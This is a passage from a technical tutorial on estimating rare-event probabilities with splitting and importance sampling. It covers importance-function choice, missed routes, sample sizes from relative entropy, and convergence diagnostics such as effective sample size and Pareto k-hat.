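Splitting also gives a separate unbiased estimate for each channel, which shows where the uncertainty lies. For the lower channel, the two importance functions gave similar values with similar confidence intervals. For the upper channel, the confidence interval was 1.8 × 10⁻¹² wide when the importance function was distance from the left well. It was 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ wide, larger than the estimate, when the importance function was the horizontal coordinate. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the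 number of evaluations, the horizontal coordinate would need roughly 1,500 times as many evaluations to give an interval as narrow as the other function's.

The horizontal coordinate probably does so badly because the particle has to move up more than across to enter the upper channel from the left well, and moving up does not raise its score. The algorithm likely discards most attempts that start this way before they get far. If the score is instead the distance from the left well, movement in any direction away from the well raises it, and the shallow basin has a score of 1.83, close to the final level of 1.9.

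According to Bréhier and colleagues, however, copies can get trapped in the basin with this choice and then fall back to the left well without raising their score, so more evaluations end with no success. The horizontal coordinate gave a non-zero estimate 92% of the time, against 62% for the other importance function. An evaluator who judged the two by that rate would therefore have picked the horizontal coordinate, which was the worse choice.

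### Many successes from few ancestors

Even with distance from the left well, which led to each channel about half the time, only about 1% of the non-zero evaluations used both channels. Bréhier and colleagues attribute this to the small number of attempts. Each evaluation ran 100 attempts to the final level, but many of the final copies shared most of their history. In one evaluation with 20 attempts at a warmer setting, all 20 final copies descended from two of the starting attempts.

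A rough calculation shows that this is normal. In the idealised case of the previous section, each replacement is a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. For p = 10⁻¹⁰ and R = 100, there are about 2,300 replacements. When the final copies are traced back, each replacement gives any two lines of descent a 2/(100 × 99) chance of meeting in a common ancestor. On average, the 100 final copies therefore descend from only about five of the starting attempts.

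The two-channel evaluations must have been less diverse than that. If each had five independent ancestors, each equally likely to go through either channel, about 94% of evaluations would have used both. When an evaluation ends with 100 successes that all went through the lower channel, they may all descend from a single early attempt that happened to go that way. The successes show that the lower channel exists, but they are almost no evidence that the upper one is unimportant.

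Ignoring shared ancestry also makes the confidence interval too narrow. In the worked example, an evaluation that finds route B has about 1,000 successes, nearly all from one starting attempt. Treating these successes as independent would give an interval from about 0.00095 to 0.00107, which looks precise but excludes the true value of 0.00006. Hardly any evaluation analyzed this way would produce an interval containing the true value, whether or not it found route B.

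### One route compared with two

The two-channel experiment does not show whether the instability comes from the two routes or from the tiny probability. Bréhier and colleagues separated these explanations with a second landscape, which has wells at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and a parameter that controls its shape. When the parameter is 1, there is a single route, over a pass at (0, 0). When it is 0.1, the centre becomes a peak, and the particle has to go around it, either mostly right and then up or mostly up and then right. These two routes are mirror images.

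They tested the three earlier importance functions and a fourth, the average of the two coordinates. With one route to success, they used four temperatures and a million evaluations each. Plain counting with 600 million attempts gave p as 0.028, 0.0021 and 0.000016 at the three warmer temperatures, in agreement with splitting. At the coldest, p was too small for plain counting. All four importance functions gave about the same scatter at every temperature.

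With two routes at that same coldest temperature, the estimates based on the horizontal coordinate varied far more than the other three, whether each evaluation used 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts. The small size of p cannot explain the difference, because p was about the same with one route as with two.

Having two routes was not enough to cause instability either, because the other three importance functions remained stable. Those three give the two mirror-image routes equal scores, but the horizontal coordinate does not. The shape of the landscape shows how unequal its scores are. Depending on the parameter, each route has either two equally high crossings, one into and one out of the region beside the central peak, or a single pass halfway.

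At 0.1 it is a single pass. Setting the slope of the landscape to zero puts the two passes at about (0.45, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.45). By symmetry, a particle at either pass has an even chance of success. But on a horizontal scale that runs from −0.9 at the start to 0.9 at the final level, the first pass is three quarters of the way along and the second is one quarter.

This is very close to the worked example. The algorithm treats all attempts that reach a horizontal coordinate of −0.45 the same. Most of them have only begun to move right and will probably fall back, like those on route A, but a few have come up and around to the second pass and have an even chance of success, like those on route B.

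### What to do before sampling

An evaluator can look for such routes before running any attempts, starting by listing the possible ways to succeed. It helps to work backwards from success, asking which states easily lead to it and how an attempt could reach them. Glasserman and colleagues did this for their queues with time reversal, a mathematical technique that describes how the process would look if it ran backwards from the rare event. This showed them that the first queue tends to overshoot and then drain. Where no such technique is available, people who know the system can often suggest routes. The most important routes to look for are unlikely to begin but easy to finish, since sampling will usually find those that are easy to begin.

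The next step is to check whether the importance function ranks each route fairly. Two attempts at the same level should have similar chances of success, whichever route they are on. Bréhier and colleagues express this as a condition on the mix of routes, which should stay about the same from one level to the next. The two conditions are closely related, because by Bayes' rule

(route's share of successes) / (route's share of attempts at the level) = (chance of success from the level on that route) / (average chance of success from the level)

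In the worked example, both sides are about 830 for route B. Rough guesses are enough for this check because the most damaging differences are factors of a hundred or more.

The evaluator can sometimes test the score directly by starting attempts at level 1 on each route. Twenty attempts on route B will produce about 10 successes, while 20 on route A will almost certainly produce none. This would show that the score is unfair, but not how often attempts reach route B on their own. The evaluator could then change the score to rank attempts on route B higher, or estimate the chance of success by each route separately and add the results. The sum is unbiased if each estimate is unbiased and no success is counted under two routes.

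The evaluation is also worth repeating with different importance functions, each chosen to favour a different route. In the two-channel experiment, only 0.04% of non-zero evaluations used the upper channel alone when the importance function was the horizontal coordinate, compared with 51% when it was distance from the left well.

But comparing only the totals from different importance functions can mislead. In the second landscape, suppose one evaluator uses the horizontal coordinate and another uses the vertical one. Because the landscape is symmetric, their estimates have exactly the same distribution. If each usually misses the route that the other finds, both will report about half the true value, so their results will agree. They would discover the problem only if they recorded which route each success took, which would show that one evaluator's successes all went right first and the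 other's all went up first.

The evaluator can also improve the importance function from one evaluation to the next, using the results so far to estimate the chance of success from each state. Bréhier and colleagues suggest this for future work. It should help when the early evaluations have sampled every important route at least a few times. If they have missed one, the updated function will have no data from that route and may rank it even lower, so the evaluator should add attempts that start on the listed routes.

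## Choosing the number of attempts

After choosing a changed process, an evaluator must decide how many attempts to run. A common rule for importance sampling bases this number on the variance. If a single attempt has relative variance v, the average of n attempts has relative variance v/n, so 100v attempts give a relative error of 10%. That many attempts are always enough, but they can be far more than necessary, because most of the variance may come from weights so rare that they hardly affect the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, found a quantity that gives both a sufficient number of attempts and a number below which the estimate usually fails.

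### Relative entropy and the required number

Suppose someone ran the original process forever and kept only the successes. They would follow a distribution F, in which a successful attempt x has probability F(x) = P(x)/p. The perfect changed process would have exactly this distribution. *Relative entropy* measures how far a real changed process Q is from it:

L = average, over successes drawn from F, of ln(F(x)/Q(x))

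Since F(x)/Q(x) is P(x)/(p × Q(x)), and P(x)/Q(x) is the weight w, this is the same as

L = average of ln(w/p), over successes drawn from F

L is zero when Q equals F, and positive otherwise. The average is over successes as the original process would produce them, and these may look quite different from the successes in the sample.

The required number of attempts is roughly exp(L). To see why, suppose that nearly all successes in F have about the same weight w. Together they have probability p under the original process, and therefore p/w under the changed one. Producing one of them takes about w/p attempts, which is exp(L). In plain counting every weight is 1, so exp(L) is 1/p, the number of attempts that gives one expected success.

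The theorem has two halves, which hold for any t of zero or more. "Pr" is a probability under F. If n = exp(L + t), then

average of |estimate/p − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2 × √Pr(ln(w/p) > L + t/2)

If instead n = exp(L − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

chance that the estimate is at least (1 − δ)p ≤ exp(−t/2) + Pr(ln(w/p) ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ)

The terms with Pr are small when ln(w/p) is about the same for most successes in F. Running many times more than exp(L) attempts then gives a good estimate, while running many times fewer almost always gives one that is too low.

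The proof of the second half uses Markov's inequality twice, with a cut-off for w/p of exp(L − t/2). Under the changed process w/p averages 1, with failures counted as zero, so a single attempt exceeds the cut-off with a chance of at most exp(−L + t/2). The chance that any of the n attempts exceeds it is at most n times that, or exp(−t/2). If none does, the whole estimate comes from weights below the cut-off. On average these contribute only a small share of p, equal to the share of F's successes that have such weights, so by Markov's inequality they rarely add up to (1 − δ)p. Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that a large variance could never prove this kind of failure, because an estimator with a large variance can still be close to p almost every time.

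The bounds are loose. For plain counting, the Pr terms vanish, and with 100/p attempts the first half limits the average relative error to 32%, although the actual figure is about 8%. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to get the best error bounds, and Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2022), in *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals*, warn that such estimates are quite inaccurate outside the limit of large L. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives necessary conditions that do not rely on a limit, using both relative entropy and a measure based on the variance of the weights.

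For Biondini's walker, L depends strongly on the changed process. When the chance of a step to the right is 0.7, direct calculation gives an exp(L) of about 2,800, and 100,000 walks give a relative error of about 17%. When the chance is 0.99, practically every walk succeeds, but exp(L) is about 3 trillion, only slightly better than the figure of about 4 trillion for plain counting.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar example, estimating the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin by sampling with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Direct calculation gives an exp(L) of about 5, and about 500 attempts reduce the relative error to 10%. Their preprint puts the required number of attempts at 1.7 × 10²⁸, but its derivation contains a sign error.

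### Log-normal weights

The gap between exp(L) and the variance is easiest to calculate when the weights are log-normal. If every attempt succeeds and w/p = exp(σZ − σ²/2), with Z standard normal as before, then w/p has mean 1 and variance exp(σ²) − 1. Under F, larger weights are more common in proportion to their size, which moves the mean of ln(w/p) from −σ²/2 to σ²/2, so L = σ²/2.

At σ = 5, exp(σ²/2) is about 270,000 and exp(σ²) is about 72 billion. With exp(σ²) attempts, the relative error calculated from the variance is 100%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 7 trillion attempts.

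*Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model* (Molchanov and Panov, 2018) gives limits for averages of this kind. As σ and the logarithm of the number of attempts grow together, the average approaches the true value if the number of attempts stays far enough above exp(σ²/2), and half the true value if it equals exp(σ²/2). An estimate can be accurate with far fewer attempts than its confidence interval requires. The usual interval assumes that the average follows a bell curve, and it becomes valid only above exp(2σ²) attempts, which is about 5 × 10²¹ at σ = 5.

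Their formula for smaller samples also gives the size of the shortfall. With n attempts, the estimate is too low by a factor of about

exp((σ − √(2 ln n))² / 2)

With n = 1, this factor is exp(σ²/2), the ratio of a single log-normal weight's mean to its median. It falls to 1 when n reaches exp(σ²/2).

At a realistic σ, the change is much more gradual than in the limit. For σ = 5, the table shows how much of the true value comes from weights so large that n attempts would produce fewer than one on average.

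| Attempts | Share of the true value from such weights |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% |
| 270,000 | 70% |
| 10 million | 42% |
| 1 billion | 16% |
| 72 billion | 5% |

An estimate from exp(σ²/2) attempts still misses most of the true value. A careful evaluator would run perhaps a thousand times that many, which is still far fewer than the 7 trillion calculated from the variance. Needing more than exp(σ²/2) attempts is consistent with the theorem. The standard deviation of ln(w/p) under F is σ, so the required number is uncertain by a factor of about exp(σ), or 150.

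The weights do not have to be exactly log-normal. *Limiting Distributions for Sums of Independent Random Products (2009)* finds the same pattern for weights that are products of many independent factors. The average is correct with more than a critical number of attempts and half the true value with exactly that number. With fewer attempts, the average does not settle on any fixed value, but its logarithm divided by the number of factors does.

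### What the estimate settles on when there are too few attempts

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the estimate fails with fewer attempts than required, but they do not say what value it takes. Choi and Glynn describe its value in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* for attempts that each consist of many independent random draws, where success depends on the mean of the draws. With too few attempts, the estimate is zero or approximates the probability of a smaller event, the part of the target that the sample can reach.

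Let each attempt consist of d draws. Under the original process, the chance that their mean is close to x is roughly exp(−d × I(x)), and under the changed process it is roughly exp(−d × J(x)). The functions I and J are called *rate functions*. A sample of n attempts will usually contain one with a mean near x if n × exp(−d × J(x)) is greater than 1, or

J(x) < ln(n)/d

Their Theorem 3.1 states that, as d grows and ln(n) grows in proportion, the estimate behaves like exp(−d × I(x*)), where x* is the successful value meeting this condition that the original process is most likely to produce. Increasing n can only add to the values within reach, so the estimate never falls on this scale (their Corollary 3.3). It rises until the sample reaches the most common kind of success and then stays level.

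Suppose an attempt takes the mean of 100 standard normal draws and succeeds if that mean exceeds 0.5. The true probability of success is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. An evaluator draws from a normal distribution centred on 1 instead, so the mean is usually between 0.8 and 1.2, and only about one attempt in 3.5 million fails.

Here I(x) = x²/2 and J(x) = (x − 1)²/2. With 1,000 attempts, ln(n)/d is 0.069, and the condition on J limits the sample to means above 0.628. The estimate therefore behaves like exp(−100 × 0.628²/2), or exp(−19.7), while the truth on the same scale is exp(−12.5). The estimate is too low by a factor of about 1,400, although all 1,000 attempts have almost certainly succeeded. The same calculation gives a factor of 44 for 10,000 attempts and 2.8 for 100,000. The sample reaches means of 0.5 when

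n = exp(100 × (0.5 − 1)²/2) = exp(12.5)

which is about 270,000 attempts.

These figures come from a limit that keeps only the exponential terms. A direct calculation for 100 draws shows that an estimate from 1,000 attempts is typically too low by a factor closer to 15,000. It also gives an L of 13.2, so exp(L) is about 540,000, and an evaluator would need several million attempts to be reasonably safe. The variance gives a similar answer in this example. The true relative variance of one attempt is about 1.2 million, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 120 million attempts.

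Centring the draws on 0.5 would have avoided the problem. Only half of the attempts would then succeed, but most of the successes would have means just above 0.5, as they do under the original process. About 570 attempts would give a relative error of 10%.

If the evaluator had instead centred the draws somewhere between 0 and 0.5, a small sample would usually contain no successes and the estimate would be zero. Choi and Glynn simulated both kinds of mistake with a threshold of 0.8. The estimates were zero until the sample was large when the changed process did not go far enough, while going too far produced non-zero estimates earlier, but they were too low. In every case the estimates stabilised near the sample size they expected from the theorem. But their sample sizes included an extra factor of 100, so the experiment supports the exponential scale of the prediction more strongly than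 exp(L) as an exact number.

A changed process with the right mean can still have a large L. In a second experiment, Choi and Glynn used draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and estimated the chance that their average exceeds 1.3. They compared two changed processes, one with exponential draws and one with normal draws, both with mean 1.3. For the same number of attempts, the normal draws gave much lower estimates. By direct calculation, each normal draw adds about 0.5 to L, so with 100 draws per attempt the required number of attempts would be around exp(50). The two processes succeed about equally often, but the normal one rarely produces the mixture of many small values and a few large ones typical of exponential draws.

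### When a large variance is harmless

In other cases the variance is enormous but the typical estimate is sound. Example 1 in Choi and Glynn extends the normal problem so that an attempt succeeds if its mean is either above a or below −2a. The evaluator centres the draws on a. With 100 draws and a = 0.5, a success on the left requires a mean below −1, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ under the changed process and a weight of at least exp(62.5). These left-hand successes raise the relative variance of a single attempt from about 6 to about 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

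With 1,000 attempts, the typical error is about 8%. The estimate leaves out the successes on the left, but their total probability is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, less than one part in 10¹⁶ of p. An evaluator who relied on the variance would instead conclude that a relative error of 10% requires 2.5 × 10¹⁹ attempts, and would prefer plain counting, which needs about 350 million.

Cérou and colleagues reduce the same effect to three possible values of w/p. Numbers that fit their conditions are:

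| Value of w/p | Chance per attempt | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 99% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.99 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 |

The values average 1 and have a variance of about a million, all but 0.01% of which comes from the largest value. For 10,000 attempts, the relative error calculated from the variance is 1,000%. But in a typical evaluation of that size, the value 100 appears about 99 times and the largest value never appears, so the estimate is within about 10% of the truth. In this example, exp(L) is about 115.

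A case of this kind led Chatterjee and Diaconis to their theorem. The computer scientist Donald Knuth used importance sampling to count the paths across a 10 × 10 grid that never cross themselves. His running estimates fluctuated hugely, but an exact count later showed that his answer of about 1.6 × 10²⁴ was surprisingly accurate.

Whether a large variance is harmless depends on how much of p the unseen successes account for and how accurate the estimate needs to be. If the left-hand target in the normal example started at −0.6 instead of −1, it would account for about 0.3% of p. The estimate would improve with more attempts until it was about 0.3% too low, which is accurate enough for most people, and then stop improving for any realistic number of attempts. If the target started at −0.5, each side would account for half of p, and the estimate would settle at half the true value.

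None of the three samples would contain a success on the left, so the evaluator needs a reason from outside the sample to believe that the unseen part is small. Without one, the evaluator can draw half of the attempts from a process centred on the right-hand target and half from one centred on the left, which takes roughly twice as many attempts as either side alone.

### Estimating a number that depends on the unknown

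All of these calculations of L used the true distribution of successes, which an evaluator does not have. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their result may not be very useful in practice because people use importance sampling precisely when they do not understand the distribution they want.

Estimating L from the sample does not solve the problem. The natural method replaces p with the estimate and averages ln(w/estimate) over the observed successes, counting each in proportion to its weight. But the estimate is the sum of the weights divided by n, so no weight can exceed n times the estimate. The average is therefore at most ln(n), and the required number calculated from it is at most n, so even a very small sample will appear large enough. The variance measured in the sample is also unreliable, and both papers propose other diagnostics.

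A rough calculation that doesn't rely on the sample is more useful. The evaluator describes a typical success under the original process, calculates its weight, and divides by a cautious lower limit for p. In the normal example, most successes should be narrow, with a mean of perhaps 0.52. When the draws are centred on 1, such an attempt has a weight of exp(50 − 52), or 0.14. If the evaluator is confident that p is at least 10⁻⁷, the required number of attempts is at most about 1.4 million, compared with the true exp(L) of 540,000. Setting the lower limit too low is safe because it increases the number of attempts. The weakness is that the calculation leaves out any route the evaluator overlooked when describing a typical success.

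An evaluator can also choose the changed process with only partial knowledge of the wanted distribution. Cérou and colleagues consider the case where this distribution is known only to belong to some class, such as all distributions with a mean of at least 0.5. Under certain conditions, the choice that performs best in the worst case is the member of the class with the smallest relative entropy with respect to the original process. In the normal example, this is the process centred on 0.5.

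### Many small evaluations or a few large ones

An evaluator can use the same number of attempts in one large evaluation or divide them among many small ones. In importance sampling, this choice doesn't affect the ordinary average, because the average of 1,000 evaluations with 1,000 attempts each exactly equals the estimate from one evaluation with a million attempts. But it greatly affects the median. In the normal example centred on 1, the median of the 1,000 small evaluations would still be about 15,000 times too low, and so would any summary that discards the highest results as outliers. Splitting with fixed levels and a fixed number of copies behaves the same way.

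In adaptive splitting, the size of each evaluation affects even the average, because the attempts in an evaluation jointly determine its levels. In the idealised case, an evaluation with R attempts has a relative variance of p^(−1/R) − 1. The next table compares four ways of using 1,000 attempts when p = 10⁻¹⁰, based on this formula. All four require about the same number of replacements.

| Evaluations | Attempts in each | Relative error of the average |
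|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 10 | 100 | 16% |
| 100 | 10 | 30% |
| 500 | 2 | about 1,400% |

Ten evaluations of 100 attempts are almost as accurate as one of 1,000, and they show how much the results vary. Much smaller evaluations waste most of the computation. Using small evaluations loses even more accuracy in the experiment by Bréhier and colleagues with a particle on a line. Based on the relative standard deviations calculated earlier, the relative error is about 260% for a single evaluation with 200 attempts and about 3,600% for the average of 20 evaluations with 10 attempts each. In larger evaluations, the final copies also descend from more of the starting attempts, so they are more likely to include several routes.

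Since adaptive splitting is unbiased at every setting, *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) recommends comparing results from different settings. The typical estimate still depends on R, however. In the idealised case, R must be about 4.7 × ln(1/p) for the median to reach 90% of p. This is about 110 attempts for p = 10⁻¹⁰, and a real problem may need many times more. It is therefore better to give each evaluation well over the number of attempts this calculation requires, and to use the remaining computation to repeat it.

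## Checking whether the estimate has converged

Most convergence checks use only the estimate and either the weight of each success or, with splitting, the number of successes from each starting attempt. These checks often detect weights that vary too much, but they cannot detect a kind of success that never appeared in the sample. Detecting that requires new attempts or outside knowledge.

### Sample variance and confidence intervals

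Most evaluators begin with the standard error. Counting the weight of a failure as zero, they compute

v = (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)/n² − estimate²/n

and report the estimate ± 1.96√v as a 95% confidence interval. Some stop sampling once v falls below a chosen tolerance, ε.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this stopping rule is unsound. They scale the weights to average 1, which for a rare event means dividing each by p. By their Theorem 2.1, v falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε at some number of attempts no larger than

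ε⁻² × 2^(1 + ε⁻³)

This limit depends only on ε, while the number of attempts needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large. For ε = 0.1 the limit is about 2 × 10³⁰³, so the theorem matters in principle but has no implications for samples of realistic size.

The proof divides the possible weights into the ranges 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. The weights average 1, so if there are a thousand ranges, at least one contributes no more than a thousandth of the average. A sample of the right size will usually contain no weights above that range, and v will be small whether or not heavier weights contribute much to the average.

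Their numerical example shows the same fault at ordinary sample sizes. They flip a fair coin 100 times and weight the result as if the coin landed heads 70% of the time. The weights have an expected value of exactly 1, but v stays fairly small from the start. By direct calculation, a typical sample of 1,000 gives an estimate of about 0.3 and a standard error of about 0.14. That makes v about 0.02, well below a tolerance of 0.1, and the confidence interval ends below 0.6.

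The relative error, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, gives a better warning. Here it is almost 50%. Chatterjee and Diaconis have no proof that relative versions of the test fail in the same way. But a relative error computed from the sample can never exceed 100%, because the sum of the squared weights is at most the square of their sum. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is therefore at most 2.96 times the estimate. With 1,000 attempts, the normal example centred on 1 typically gives an estimate about 15,000 times too low, so the interval around it cannot contain p.

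Choi and Glynn's *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* describes two ways in which the sample relative variance can be temporarily small. In the first, the sample contains many successes with moderate weights but none of the kind the original process usually produces, and the estimate is too low. In the second, the sample includes the successes that make up most of p but not those that make up most of the variance, which can be different successes because the variance depends on squared weights. The interval is then narrower than the true variance implies, but the estimate may be accurate, as in the earlier example with a negligible target on the left.

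Even without missing routes, the variance can be much harder to estimate than p. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues showed that the relative error of a method's variance estimate can grow without bound as the event becomes rarer, even if the method's relative variance stays bounded. That error depends on the fourth power of the deviations from the mean. For log-normal weights with σ = 2, estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 5,400 attempts, but estimating the variance with the same relative error takes about 920 million. With plain counting, both estimates need about the same number of attempts.

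### Running averages and repeated evaluations

Evaluators often plot the running average, which is the estimate recalculated after each attempt, and stop when the line becomes flat. They may also repeat the evaluation and check that the results agree.

An example that Chatterjee and Diaconis use for another purpose shows why neither check is enough. Suppose the changed process has a million equally likely outcomes. One has a weight of 500,000.5 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, so the average weight is 1. Until the heavily weighted outcome appears, the running average is exactly 0.5 and the sample variance is zero. An evaluation with 1,000 attempts misses that outcome 99.9% of the time and returns half the true value, as described for this estimator in the first section.

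The median wait for the heavy outcome is about 693,000 attempts. If it occurs then, the running average jumps from 0.5 to 1.22 and drifts back down until the next one. A success of weight w found at attempt m raises the average by about w/m. A jump followed by a slow decline shows that the sample had been missing a heavy kind of success, and that the flat line before it was weak evidence of convergence. Discarding the jump as an outlier would make the estimate too low again. Stopping right after the jump is also unwise, because one occurrence is very weak evidence of how often that kind of success happens.

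A running average can keep jumping for a long time. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017) plotted 100 running averages for a simple pair of exponential distributions whose importance weights have infinite variance. Some still made large jumps after 100,000 draws.

Agreement between evaluations rules out a missed route only if a single evaluation would find that route fairly often. If each evaluation has a probability π of finding a route, it takes about 3/π evaluations to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. In the two-route example, that is 60 evaluations. With ten evaluations, the chance reaches 95% only if π is at least 26%. Repeating the evaluation is still the simplest way to measure ordinary scatter, particularly in adaptive splitting, where the attempts within an evaluation affect one another.

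### Effective sample size and the largest weight

The effective sample size is

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size (ESS), computed from the weights of the successes, equals the number of successes if they all have the same weight and is close to 1 if one weight dominates. This version of ESS gives no information beyond the relative error, although evaluators often treat it as a separate check. If v is the squared standard error and n is the number of samples, then v divided by the square of the estimate is exactly 1/ESS − 1/n.

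Chatterjee and Diaconis propose looking at the largest weight's share of the total:

Q = largest weight / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

They average Q over many repetitions of the sample, call the result q, and suggest accepting the sample size n if q is below a threshold such as 0.01. Unlike an estimated variance, Q always lies between 0 and 1, so averaging it over repeated simulations gives a reliable estimate of q. The drawback is having to repeat the whole sample many times. For a single sample, Q is closely related to ESS, because 1/ESS always lies between Q² and Q.

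In the coin example with 1,000 attempts, the largest weight typically makes up over 40% of the total, and the effective sample size (ESS) is about 4. In the normal example, the largest weight makes up roughly three quarters of the total, so both samples clearly fail the convergence check. For Knuth's count of paths across a grid, q was above 0.2 at 1,000 attempts, began to fall noticeably around 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000.

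A large q reliably indicates a large expected error, because Theorem 2.3 shows that q must be small if the expected error is small. However, the theorem's bound is too weak to supply a useful threshold. A small q does not always mean that the error is small. In the example with a million outcomes, 1,000 attempts usually give 1,000 equal weights, so Q is 0.001 and ESS is 1,000, but the estimate is half the true value.

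In the normal example, the weights rise steadily from the sampled successes to the missing ones, so the few attempts that come closest to the missing successes dominate the total. In the example with a million outcomes, there are no weights between the light ones and the heavy one. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that q works for a family of models from statistical physics, as long as no first-order phase transition occurs between the sampled temperature and the target temperature. Such a transition is an abrupt change in the typical state and can create such a gap in the weights.

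In splitting with fixed levels, every success has the same weight, so the evaluator should instead use the total number of successes from each starting attempt. In the two-route example, about 99% of the successes usually come from one starting attempt in evaluations that found route B. In evaluations that missed it, the largest share from any one starting attempt is usually 10% to 30%, so the check looks better in the evaluations whose estimates are too low.

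### The shape of the tail

The Pareto test estimates how quickly large weights become rarer as their size increases. From a sample of S weights, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry take the largest S/5 or 3√S, whichever is fewer. For 1,000 attempts, that is 95 weights. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to these weights and report its estimated shape parameter, k̂. A larger k̂ means a heavier tail. If the true shape is k, the variance is infinite when k is at least 0.5, and the mean is infinite when k is at least 1.

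Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) published the current version under the same title. A software guide, Vehtari's *Pareto-khat diagnostics*, explains how to use it:

- At k̂ of 0.5 or more, the ordinary standard error is untrustworthy.
- Below 0.7, the bias from *Pareto smoothing* is negligible. This method replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve.
- Above 0.7, smoothing rarely helps.
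- At 1 or more, the estimate of the mean is not valid.

The limit on k̂ is stricter for small samples. With 400 draws, k̂ must be below 0.62, and a k̂ of about 0.64 requires more than 560 draws. Both figures fit the formula 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of draws. The formula reaches 0.7 at about 2,200 draws.

The guide tests the method on 4,000 draws from distributions with increasingly heavy tails. The usual checks for Markov chains all look good, but k̂ correctly identifies the three distributions with infinite variance. Halving the error would take about 5 times as many draws for the first of these and 10 times as many for the second, instead of the usual 4, and no number of draws would be enough for the third, which has no finite mean.

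The test is useful even when theory guarantees a finite variance, because a finite sample can behave as if the variance were infinite. The weights in the normal example are log-normal, so all their moments are finite, but with 1,000 attempts k̂ would be far above 1. For a rare event, the evaluator should apply the test to the weights of successes, since large weights on failures add nothing to the estimate.

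A low k̂ describes only the tail of the weights that the sampling produced. If all of those weights came from one route, the fitted curve gives no information about any other route. Smoothing cannot make up for a missing route either. The 2017 version caps every smoothed weight at the largest weight observed.

### A formula for the remaining error

Choi and Glynn propose a different measure, *logarithmic relative accuracy*, based on rate functions. As before, each attempt consists of d draws, and I and J are the rate functions of the original and changed processes. Write the number of attempts as n = exp(r × d). If the changed process is the kind of shift used in the normal example, their Theorem 4.1 becomes

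accuracy = min over successful x of [I(x) + ½ × max(r − J(x), 0)] − min over successful x of I(x)

and the relative error of the estimate is roughly exp(−d × accuracy). For a kind of success that the sample can reach, the error shrinks as more attempts produce it. For one that it cannot reach, the error is its whole contribution to p.

In the earlier two-sided normal example where the left-hand target starts at −0.6, the formula implies that the error falls until about 60,000 attempts and then stays at about 0.4% (the exact figure is 0.3%) until about 2 × 10²⁶ attempts. With 10 million attempts, the relative error estimated from the sample would typically be only 0.08%, so the confidence interval would almost certainly be too narrow to contain p.

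Choi and Glynn present this measure as a diagnostic, but calculating it requires the true rate functions and the full set of successful values. An evaluator who did not know about the left-hand target would leave that target out of the formula too. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing sampling methods in advance than for checking a finished sample.

### A theorem about false passes

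Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, proves that any diagnostic computed from the output of an independence Metropolis-Hastings sampler can pass when the result is wrong. This sampler draws each proposal from a fixed distribution. It accepts the proposal with probability equal to the new weight divided by the current weight, capped at 1, and otherwise repeats the current value. The evaluator runs several such sequences, called chains, and takes plain averages.

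A common check is R̂, which compares the spread between chains with the spread within them. For chains of length k,

R̂ = √( ((k − 1) × W + B) / (k × W) )

where W is the average variance within a chain and B is k times the variance of the chain averages. A value close to 1 counts as a pass.

Brown compares the real target distribution with an alternative whose weights are proportional to the target's everywhere outside one region. He imagines running a sampler for each with the same random numbers. If no proposal falls in the region, the two outputs are identical, so every diagnostic gives the same result for both. If the chains have converged to the alternative, they pass the diagnostics even though their averages are wrong for the real target.

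His Theorem 8 gives a lower bound on the probability of a false pass:

(chance of a pass under the alternative) − (chance that any chain's average is inaccurate under the alternative) − (chance that any proposal enters the region)

Suppose the first chance is 95% and the second is 1%. If each proposal has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the region, and four chains make 1,000 proposals each, the chance that any of them enters it is 0.4%. The probability of a false pass is then at least 93.6%. Theorem 7 shows that for R̂ this probability approaches 1 under certain conditions, including that the chance of entering the region approaches 0.

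These theorems cover only independence Metropolis-Hastings, and they do not show how often such regions occur in practice. The paper is a preprint by one author, who states that he used language models to develop technical parts of the proofs. But Theorem 8 has a short proof that a reader can check by hand, and its main idea does not depend on how the sampler accepts proposals.

### Changing the importance function

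Splitting is unbiased for every importance function, so evaluations with different functions estimate the same p. Bréhier and colleagues use this as a test by running enough evaluations with each function for the confidence intervals to overlap. If the intervals remain apart, at least one function probably needs more evaluations, or the program has a fault.

When two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, their estimates differ by 2.77 times the standard error of the difference. If the averages followed a bell curve, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. Overlap is much weaker evidence of agreement than a gap is of disagreement, especially when one interval is wide. In the two-route example, the interval from an evaluation that missed route B lies entirely inside the interval from one that found it, even though the estimates differ by a factor of 100.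 The evaluator should therefore also require each interval to be narrow relative to its estimate.

Intervals can be narrow and overlap but still be wrong if all the importance functions miss the same route, or if they miss different ones, as with the mirror-image routes described earlier. A similar test for importance sampling compares estimates from different changed processes.

### Starting from known successes

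An evaluator who already knows a way to succeed can compare the weight of that success with the weights in the sample. The known success may come from an expert or an earlier run, but it should be typical of what the original process produces.

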